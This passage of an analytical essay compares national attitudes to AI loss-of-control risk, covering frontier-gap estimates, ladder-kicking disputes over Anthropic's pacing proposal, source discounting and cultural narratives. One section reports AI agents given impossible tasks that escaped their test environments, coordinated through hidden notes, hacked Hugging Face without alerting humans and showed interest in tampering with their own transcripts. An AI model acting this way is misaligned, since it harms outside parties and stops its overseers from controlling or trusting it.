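If distance from the frontier explains Chinese attitudes, the size of that distance matters. Evaluators usually express it as the number of months since an American model reached the level of the best Chinese models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports those from its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* has the most recent estimates.

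| Period | Models compared with the frontier | Months behind | Estimate by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Leading open-weight models | 6 to 10 | AI Security Institute | NDTV |
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | CAISI | The Decoder |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 | AI Security Institute | NDTV |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 | Mozilla | Tom's Hardware |
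| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI | Tom's Hardware |

Most of the models on the list are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, because Chinese companies usually release their models that way. The estimates differ even for the same model. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and said the gap was widening, whereas an index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda.

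Rankings can also change within weeks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 placed third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, claimed a record-low performance gap of about 3%. Some weeks later, Tom's Hardware reported scores from the firm Artificial Analysis of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, which is 28% lower. The firm had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models, which accounts for part of that gap. Tom's Hardware nonetheless expects the lag to grow to as much as nine months, as Washington limits access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

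All of these estimates are under a year, which is a problem for the timeline argument. A nine-month lag cannot reduce the chance of AGI within ten years from 70% to 15%. The lag shouldn't matter much to the forecast anyway, since AGI built in California would affect China too. If Chinese advisers expect AGI much later than American researchers do, they are interpreting roughly the same progress differently.

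A defender of the distance explanation can argue that concern depends on first-hand experience, and that officials take a model seriously once companies in their own country have built something like it. If so, Chinese concern should trail American concern by several months and then catch up, even if the gap between the two countries' models never closes. Some of the record fits this pattern. In July 2026 Xi made his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in the DigiChina forum. In September China's AI regulator raised the same risk, according to a headline in AI Safety in China. In November, when the gap was probably widening again, Xi repeated to Trump that AI must stay under human control. That fits the experience version better than one in which concern depends on how close China is to the leading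 laboratories.

Arcesati doubts, however, that Xi's words show a worry about AI with aims of its own. "Controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese policy, and officials have used it to mean political control, cybersecurity and reliance on domestic technology.

Some Chinese warnings also came far too early to be explained by Chinese developers catching up with the leading laboratories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them. The institute campaigns for international limits on AI, so it had reason to pick the most encouraging statements, but the dates are still informative. In July 2023, when Chinese developers were well behind, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. At the same meeting, Zeng Yi of the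 Chinese Academy of Sciences said that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that some prominent Chinese figures repeat messages that officials have asked them to promote. If that happened here, officials must already have wanted the message promoted in 2023.

### Who learned what from the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case for examining how information spreads. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a test built from real software vulnerabilities. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for other ways to succeed. They got out of their closed test environments, passed notes to one another, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. ChinaTalk, summarising the later investigations, reports that no agent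 alerted a human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts.

Hugging Face's engineers learned of the attack from their own logs. They tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, but the details of the hack triggered those models' safeguards, so they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. On 20 July Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had said the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that limits on American models only made the country less competitive. The next day OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). Sacks was very well connected for an outsider, but he seems to have drawn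 his conclusion before this fact, the most alarming one, was public.

OpenAI's staff therefore had a short head start. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published their joint investigation, and OpenAI published its own. Both reports also came out in Chinese, and the newspaper of China's science ministry carried a detailed account three days later. Officials in Beijing could then read almost everything that officials in Washington could.

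People's conclusions depended much less on access. *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), a commentary from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, called the breach the week's most important news, ahead of the quarrel between Washington and Beijing over whose models the world should use. On the Chinese site Weibo, state-led accounts promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model" alongside another about the Chinese model that had helped. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the security company Qihoo 360, was more worried about agents that keep trying indefinitely, and wanted automatic cut-offs. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing expects such threats to reach China eventually but does not yet consider them urgent.

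That last judgement somewhat supports the distance explanation. Chinese readers had the facts, but the attack had happened to somebody else, and they could easily treat it as an American failure. By the same reasoning, Washington should have been the most alarmed capital, since both the attacker and the victim were American.

The breach also cannot have started Chinese leaders' talk of losing control. Premier Li Qiang used the phrase in June, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Xi gave his Shanghai speech on 17 July, four days before OpenAI's announcement. The Mythos disclosure in April came early enough to have influenced both men, but so did many other events.

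### Why closeness might reduce concern

There are good reasons to expect the opposite pattern. People near a laboratory depend on it for salaries, taxes and investment returns, and its host government also gains military and diplomatic advantages. But if something went badly wrong, the damage could be worldwide. A host that keeps most of the benefit and bears only a fraction of the harm can rationally accept a risk that other countries would refuse, even if everyone agrees on the odds. It would also have a motive to deceive itself about the danger.

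Incentives are less simple for companies, which may gain from exaggerating some dangers while playing down others. O'Shaughnessy noted that the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023 covered only models more powerful than any that existed. A company could sound very worried about future models and avoid scrutiny of the products it was already selling.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people most confident in a technology are those at a middle distance from it, rather than those closest to it. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures were fairly uncertain about them because they knew how many assumptions went into them. Managers and military users who were committed to the missiles, but did not do the measuring themselves, had few doubts. Uncertainty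 was higher again among people who were hostile to the programme or loyal to a rival such as the bomber. The trough in the title is the dip that these confident users form on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

Applied to AI, the curve puts researchers at one end and hostile outsiders at the other. Investors, executives and the ministers who have tied their country's prosperity to the industry are in the middle. This fits the contrast between Trump and the far gloomier Alexandr Wang of Meta. It could also explain why a government with its own testers might worry more than one that relies on what companies tell it, because some of its officials now produce the knowledge themselves. But the United States also has testers, at CAISI, and Trump is still confident.

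MacKenzie sketched his curve from several case studies and did not fit it to survey data. It describes uncertainty about whether a technology works as its builders claim, and an engineer can be very unsure of a missile's accuracy without being afraid of it. Applying the trough to loss of control assumes that doubts about how a model behaves lead to fears about what it might do.

Nuclear power is a more familiar comparison. Surveys have often found that people who live near established plants support nuclear energy more than the general population does, though the results vary by site. Jobs and local taxes are an obvious reason, and residents also get used to a plant that has run for thirty years without an accident. People who were frightened may also have moved away or never moved there, in which case living nearby did not change anyone's mind. The same explanations could apply to a town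 full of AI engineers. Its residents would also have less reason to worry about where they live, because a nuclear accident would harm the plant's neighbours first, whereas a runaway AI would endanger people in San Francisco no more than people in Lagos.

### Laboratories and their host governments

Closeness to the leading edge of AI explains the views of laboratories better than those of states. It explains why some of the most detailed warnings come from inside the companies, and why their staff tend to expect AGI sooner than most people do. But it doesn't fully explain the laboratories' views either. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, visitors to the Shanghai conference found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and several people they spoke to blamed American chip restrictions for leaving little computing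 power for tests. This was in July, when the gap with the leading laboratories was near its narrowest. By October there were signs of change, including a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The United States is the hardest case to explain by distance. It hosts most of the frontier companies, yet its president is the least alarmed of the leaders compared at the start, and federal policy has reversed course although the laboratories have not moved. Information did reach Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after ChatGPT appeared, more policymakers came to believe that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these beliefs give a government a reason to develop AI quickly.

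Suppose the two invented governments also both think that, if AGI arrives, there is a 30% chance that a rival gets it first and uses it to dominate them. Over ten years, the host faces a 21% chance of domination and a 14% chance of catastrophe from AGI itself. For the distant government, the figures are 4.5% and 3%. Domination is one and a half times as likely as catastrophe in both cases, because a shorter timeline raises both risks by the same factor. Hosting a laboratory may convince ministers that AGI is close, but whether they then slow down or speed up depends on which danger they find more believable and whether they think their rival would slow down too.

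## The suspicion that warnings serve the leading country

A government that doubts its rival would slow down may also wonder why people in the rival's country are warning about danger. In September 2026 the head of an American AI company called on the industry to slow down and, in the same essay, urged the US government to keep advanced chips out of China. Chinese officials and state media responded that he was trying to hold China back, an accusation known as ladder-kicking.

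If people in lagging countries usually suspect that warnings about AI serve the leading country, they could see the same evidence as people in leading countries and still be less worried. The suspicion explains a lot about which agreements governments resist, but much less about how dangerous they think AI is.

### Tariffs and nuclear weapons

The image of the ladder comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who complained in 1841 that Britain had built up its industry behind tariffs and then recommended free trade to everyone else. The Cambridge economist Ha-Joon Chang revived it in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), arguing that Britain and the United States had protected their young industries, and that rich countries later used loans and trade agreements to stop poor ones from doing the same. Critics such as the trade historian Douglas Irwin replied that Britain and the United States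 may have grown rich for other reasons. Even if tariffs did little for growth, Chang could still complain of a double standard.

India made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Five countries had done so, most recently China. Every other member had to promise never to acquire the bomb, whereas the five promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory. After India's 1998 tests, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended them in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

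India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954. Indian governments never denied that nuclear weapons were dangerous, but they rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep the bomb for having built it early. Those five clearly gained from the treaty, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about the danger of more countries having the bomb.

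The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered members help with civilian nuclear power in return for restraint. A country that hears calls for restraint on AI can reasonably ask what it would get.

### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that gave two reasons for slowing down AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the breach of Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

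Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevented such agreements. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that none of this meant halting the training of models.

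In the essay, Amodei also urged Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres in other countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. He wrote that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

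These measures follow from the rest of Amodei's argument. He held that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed, because otherwise those projects would overtake them (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). A bigger lead would therefore leave more time for safety work.

A hypothetical example shows why the measures matter so much to a country that is behind. Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead of a follower, with capability measured in months of normal progress. The table shows four ways the next year could go.

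| Policy | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Only the leader slows, to half speed | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Both slow to half speed | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| The leader slows to half speed and chip controls cut the follower to a quarter | 6 months | 3 months | 15 months |

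A slowdown by the leader alone lets the follower catch up, which is the opposite of ladder-kicking. In the third row the ranking freezes, and in the fourth the leader becomes more cautious while pulling further ahead. Amodei was aiming for something like the fourth. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his view that his measures, if carried out well, would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" within three to five years. The example is too simple because followers learn from the leader's models, so a slowdown at the top would probably slow them a little too.

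Someone who sincerely feared both runaway AI and the Chinese government could have written this essay, but so could someone who mainly wanted to protect an American company from Chinese competitors. In a separate paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic also set out "what's required to ensure America stays ahead" and described the controls on chip exports as "incredibly successful".

### How Beijing answered

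The first reply came within a day, in an editorial in Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb China's AI and keep China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial objected in particular to the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the internal parameters that hold what a model has learned. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) lists these measures and summarises the editorial's charge that Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese development first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. This description is hostile but fairly close to what he proposed.

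Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in ...", but the remark may have come from a separate dispute. ABC News quotes the ministry only on that dispute, from the week before, when American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. The ministry called that accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

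Global Times also interviewed three Chinese experts. One, the technology policy commentator Xiang Ligang, thought Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation and for restrictions on China in the same essay. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that cheap Chinese open-source models threaten Anthropic's business.

Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, made the most general argument. Once people believe a technology will decide the future of civilisation, he said, its maker becomes "strategic infrastructure", which makes the company more important to policymakers, raises barriers to competitors and increases its valuation. AI companies therefore have strong short-term reasons to describe their products as more dangerous than they are. His argument would apply equally to a Chinese company.

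Many Americans were suspicious too. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Global Times drew some of the doubts in its report from the BBC, The Atlantic and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya. Distrust of Amodei's motives can't explain much of the difference between China and the United States, because people in both countries felt it.

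### How much should an interested source count?

People who call a warning self-serving may be reasonably discounting a source that has something to gain. They may instead hold a motivated belief, sincerely doubting the danger but largely because doubting it suits them. Or they may be dismissing the warning deliberately, while privately thinking it could be right.

Discounting is the only one of these that can be calculated. Suppose an official in a lagging country initially sees a 10% chance that frontier AI is seriously dangerous. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100 and absent in 900. The official then hears a warning, either from a source with no stake or from one that would gain from alarm.

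| | Source with no stake | Source that gains from alarm |
|---|---|---|
| How often it warns if the danger is real | 90% (90 of 100) | 90% (90 of 100) |
| How often it warns if there is no danger | 10% (90 of 900) | 80% (720 of 900) |
| Total warnings | 180 | 810 |
| Chance that the danger is real, given a warning | 90 of 180, or 50% | 90 of 810, or 11% |

The same warning that raises the official's belief from 10% to 50% in one case raises it only to 11% when it comes from a company with a stake in the issue. An official who barely reacts to such a company's warning may therefore be reasoning soundly.

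But the official still ends up at 11%, slightly above the starting point. Discounting can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning is evidence of safety only if the source is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. People who began with a 10% fear of catastrophe and now call the whole thing a fraud need a reason beyond discounting the warning.

Discounting one source also does not weaken the others. Suppose the official at 11% then hears a second warning from someone with no stake, who warns as often as the disinterested source in the table. That person would warn in 81 of the 90 cases where the danger is real and in 72 of the 720 where it is not, so the chance that the danger is real rises to 81 out of 153, or 53%. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, could plausibly be such a source. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026)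 reports that he has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%.

A second source makes a warning more credible to an official only if the official considers that source independent. An official in Beijing may assume that American companies, evaluators and professors all want America to stay ahead, and would then find ten of their warnings little more convincing than one. The same official would have much less reason to discount a warning from a Chinese scientist.

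It's hard to say whether 80% is a fair figure for Amodei. He writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so he evidently doesn't call for a slowdown in all circumstances. A critic could answer that Anthropic had much less of a lead to protect in 2023. His promise to let in outside evaluators before any rival did is some evidence of sincerity, because it exposes his own company to criticism. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and a warning is less convincing when the person giving it expects to lose nothing by it.

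Motivated belief is hard to distinguish from discounting a source for its interests, because people who believe what suits them don't feel dishonest. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can find reasons that seem reasonable. The ladder-kicking charge works well as such a reason because it is often partly true. A minister who has promised voters growth from AI could assume an 80% chance that foreign warnings would come even if there were no danger, and never ask how likely companies at home would be to offer reassurance if the danger were real. Chinese developers of open-source models benefit financially when such models are considered safe, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its interests should also discount these developers' reassurances.

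Deliberate dismissal would show in a government's conduct. Officials might mock a warning in public but pay for defences against the same danger, or drop their objections once a rival offered better terms. In China, the mockery came with open concern. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for a system to manage AI security risks that same weekend, and KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) notes that Chinese leaders have themselves warned about AI. Reasonable scepticism about Amodei seems the best explanation for most of the Chinese replies, probably with some bargaining.

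### Trump's suspicion

On the day Guo accused Amodei of fearmongering, Trump said people who wanted limits on AI were helping China. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). In his view, the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In another post that day, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX".

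Trump and Beijing reacted to the same essay, but Beijing thought it served America, while Trump thought the campaign behind it served China. Each focused on the part that would hurt their own side. A slowdown in American laboratories would help China catch up, as in the second row of the table on pacing, while chip controls would hurt China. According to NDTV, Trump and Amodei agree that China must not catch up, although Trump has been willing to sell China some fairly advanced chips.

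Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. He meant this to raise suspicion, but the discounting example suggests the opposite conclusion. If strict rules would ruin the companies, their leaders should be very unlikely to ask for them without a real danger, so the request should count for more. Liu's theory that alarm makes AI companies richer is a much better reason for doubt, but Trump can't easily use it because he says regulation would bankrupt them.

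He also had personal and political reasons to prefer good news about AI. The New Republic reports that his 2026 financial disclosures show millions of dollars of share purchases in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, and that he launched a $500 billion venture to build AI infrastructure. Midterm elections were approaching, and AP describes voters' hostility to data centres as a political liability for him. There is a serious possibility that these interests shaped what he believed about AI, though they don't show that he privately believed the warnings. They also suggest that some of his anger was about local opposition to data centres rather than fear of losing control of AI.

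### Access and capacity

Developing countries have complained about restraint in milder terms. At the Paris summit on AI in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said that governing AI was also about ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had warned the UN General Assembly the previous September of an "oligopoly of knowledge" in AI. The summit series began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, and India named the one it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit.

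The unequal distribution of computing power helps explain the complaint. According to the Korea Times, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, which leaves around 5% for everyone else, including India, Japan, the Gulf states, Africa and Latin America. The newspaper adds that many governments want a say in AI standards but lack the capacity to build rival frontier models. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi, worries that other countries will have little influence over the rules if the United States and China set the pace.

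A country without a frontier laboratory has little to fear from a pause in frontier development, which would give it time to catch up or at least adapt. Restrictions on chips or freely downloadable models would hurt it more, because its companies often build on them. The government of Kenya or Bangladesh could therefore support a slowdown at laboratories in California and still oppose most of the controls that Amodei wanted to go with it.

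Asking for access to AI is also very different from accusing anyone of using safety warnings to hold others back. Officials in poor countries may talk about computing power because they need it, and say little about loss of control because other problems seem more immediate. Their conduct at the United Nations doesn't suggest that they see safety as a trick. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Both had more than a hundred co-sponsors and passed without a vote. Governments give up very little by backing such texts, but many of them evidently saw no contradiction between safety and access.

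### The risk and the remedy

If the suspicion made people think the danger was smaller, critics of Amodei would probably have called the danger exaggerated or unreal. The table shows what five of them said.

| Critic | Suspected motive | View of the danger | View of the remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo Jiakun, Chinese foreign ministry | Confrontation with China | None given | All parties should work together | ABC News |
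| Global Times editorial | Containing China | Excluding China would raise "risks of loss of control" | Rejects technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies" | The Straits Times |
| Liu Shaoshan | Higher valuations and more influence on policy | Companies exaggerate, but long-term risks are serious | Objects to mixing safety with security and commerce | Global Times |
| Dave Karpf | Anthropic's commercial position | A commercial race makes serious harm more likely | Doubts that the industry should police itself | Karpf |
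| Donald Trump | A conspiracy that pleases China | A hoax | Rejects new guardrails | The New Republic and AP |

Only Trump, who heads the country that leads in AI, denied the danger outright. The Global Times editorial used loss of control as an argument for including China. That argument served Beijing's interests, and five critics are not a representative sample. Still, they look much like India's government in 1968, which accepted that nuclear weapons were dangerous but refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

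The ladder-kicking explanation fits Europe less well. The European Union has about a third of China's computing capacity, so a freeze would leave it even further behind the leading country than China. If being behind made governments suspicious, the EU should have been at least as hostile as China. But four days after Amodei's essay, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that frontier AI should slow down. Britain is also well behind the United States, and its prime minister has issued some of the strongest warnings.

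The obvious difference is that Amodei wanted controls on China and cooperation with democracies. Suspicion seems to depend more on whether the proposed restraint is aimed at a country than on how far behind that country is. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in remarks reported by ABC News, described the problem from Beijing's side, asking what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while denying it frontier computing power. The American legal scholar Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a deal on pacing that leaves it permanently in second place.

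A proposal to slow down without any chip controls would be a good test of whether Chinese officials objected mainly to the controls. If they did, they should receive it far more warmly than they received Amodei's essay. If they rejected it too, either they don't find the danger very convincing or they think they can win the race.

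## Science fiction and cultural beliefs about machines

Most people saw a rebellious computer in a film years before they used a chatbot. Films, novels and religious ideas may have led some societies to expect trouble from intelligent machines and others to expect help, so two countries could react very differently to the same news about AI research. The usual contrast is between Western audiences, who grew up with *The Terminator*, and Japanese audiences, who grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot. There is decent evidence that stories affect how people picture AI, but much less evidence that they affect how likely people think AI is to escape human control.

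### From Frankenstein to Astro Boy

Western writers have told stories about creations that turn on their makers for at least two centuries. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which came out of four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes this tradition. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a creature made of flesh rises against the man who made it. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which the robots destroy their masters. *The Terminator* (1984) and the television series *Westworld* tell much the same story. One researcher at the workshops analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

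Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal reviewed 300 books, films and other works, mostly in English. They found four common hopes about AI and four fears that mirror them. The descriptions below follow *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024).

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI greatly extends human life | Inhumanity: people lose part of their humanity |
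| Ease: AI does the work | Obsolescence: people lose their sense of purpose |
| Gratification: AI provides friendship and romance | Alienation: people stop dealing with one another |
| Dominance: AI protects or spreads a way of life | Uprising: AI escapes human control and sets out to destroy humanity |

Only the last fear is about losing control, so someone raised on gloomy science fiction might mainly worry about loneliness or idleness. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and a colleague presented all eight stories to the British public. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports that only two of the stories left people seeing more benefit than cause for concern, and that a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

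*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, a review by Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), gives the fullest account of the Japanese half of the contrast. In Japanese fiction, the robot Astro Boy fights evil and saves lives, and the robotic cat Doraemon lives with an ordinary family and helps their young son out of trouble. The reviewers think such characters became popular partly because of animism, the belief that spirits live in things other than people. In Shinto, *kami*, or divine spirits, inhabit mountains, seas and flowers, and more than 80% of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. Given these beliefs, the idea of a machine with something like a soul is not very surprising. One 400-year-old temple in Kyoto has a robot that delivers Buddhist sermons.

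Medieval Christians ranked everything in a "great chain of being" that ran from rocks through plants, animals and humans up to God. Yam and colleagues argue that people who still think of humans as special in this way will react badly to clever machines for two reasons. They will see machines as outsiders, and people generally treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. They will also see a thinking machine as a challenge to humanity's place near the top. In *Uncanny Valets*, the historian of science Amanda Rees makes a similar argument about cultures that worship a single god, where people have tended to draw a sharp line between humans and animals and between mind and body.

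Unlike national wealth, science fiction could explain why Morning Consult found distrust of AI mainly in rich English-speaking countries, which are the home market for Hollywood films about killer robots.

Audiences nearly everywhere watch Hollywood films. Bode and colleagues surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in the winter of 2022–23, asking about AI in weapons. Most respondents in every country knew the main English-language stories, and people in all four readily connected the story of a machine uprising with *The Terminator*. Since these stories are well known in all four countries, exposure to them can't by itself explain why some countries are more afraid than others, although people may take them more seriously in some places.

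### Rebellious machines in Asia

The contrast also depends heavily on which Asian stories one picks. Japanese folklore includes *tsukumogami*, household tools that acquire spirits after a hundred years, and in one medieval tale they take revenge on the owners who threw them away. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, nearly three decades before Astro Boy appeared. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the "uncanny valley", the idea that a robot becomes more unsettling as it comes to look almost human. One Japanese respondent in the survey by Bode and colleagues named *AI Collapse*, a 2020 film in which a medical AI begins deciding who deserves to live.

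India also has films about machine uprisings. In *Enthiran* (2010, released in Hindi as *Robot*), a scientist builds an android for the military, a rival tampers with it, and it builds an army of copies of itself. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly such films, yet Indians were the most hopeful of the four publics about military AI. Animism doesn't explain India well either. Many Hindus bless their tools, vehicles and computers during the festival of Ayudha Puja, but in GlobeScan's survey young Indians were among the most likely to call the dangers of AI very serious.

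In China, a tale about a disobedient machine appears in the *Liezi*, an ancient Daoist text. An inventor presents King Mu with a mechanical performer, which winks at the king's concubines. The furious king is about to have the inventor executed, but the man saves himself by taking the machine apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue.

The best-known modern example is MOSS, the computer in the *Wandering Earth* films, which are based on a novella by Liu Cixin. In the first film (2019), MOSS runs a space station and decides to abandon the Earth to save a store of human embryos, but an astronaut sets it on fire. In *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), a scene during the credits reveals that MOSS helped cause a series of disasters. It has concluded that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humanity. MOSS is much closer to what AI safety researchers fear than a robot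 that hates people, because it reaches this conclusion by pursuing a goal that people gave it.

*The Wandering Earth II*, a Chinese blockbuster about a computer that escapes control, earned about 4 billion yuan (some $600 million). The state-owned China Film Group helped produce it, and Chinese censors evidently did not object. Two years later, young Chinese people were among the least worried in GlobeScan's survey. One film is a small part of a culture, and many viewers probably remember the enormous engines that push the Earth through space better than a scene in the credits. Still, the film was one of China's biggest hits, so a lack of frightening stories is a weak explanation for Chinese calm.

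Cave and Dihal have also looked beyond English-language fiction. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* describes a follow-up project, Global AI Narratives, which has held workshops with local experts to learn how other societies imagine intelligent machines. Knowing a society's stories is only a start, because audiences may not believe them.

### Do East Asians like robots more?

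Some studies support the popular picture. In the review by Yam and colleagues, Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean people did, and Spanish parents were more negative about robots that teach children than Korean or Japanese parents were. Folk, Wu and Heine reported in 2025 that East Asians expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than Westerners did, partly because they were more inclined to see human qualities in technology.

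Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tested Japan's reputation for liking robots in a study published in 2007. They gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. Americans were the most positive, Mexicans the most negative, and the Japanese less positive than their reputation suggested. About half the sample came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so it did not represent the general public.

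In 2009, Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university using an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas and so may detect attitudes they would not state openly. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups had more pleasant associations with people than with robots. Both also associated weapons more strongly with robots than with people, and this association was only slightly stronger among the American staff. A later comparison of Japanese and European participants found similar levels of fear.

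Yam and colleagues suggest that familiarity with robots may make people more or less accepting of them, since people who deal with real robots also see them fail. They admit that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested, including the idea that animism leads to acceptance. Rees offers a more practical explanation, that companies in Japan and South Korea retrain and redeploy workers whose jobs go to robots. If that is right, East Asian workers may welcome robots because robots have been less likely to put them out of work.

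Individual differences may matter more than cultural ones. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 20 countries that included standard measures of national culture, such as uncertainty avoidance, a society's discomfort with unpredictable situations. Age, sex and education explained people's views of AI better than these measures did.

### What people want from AI

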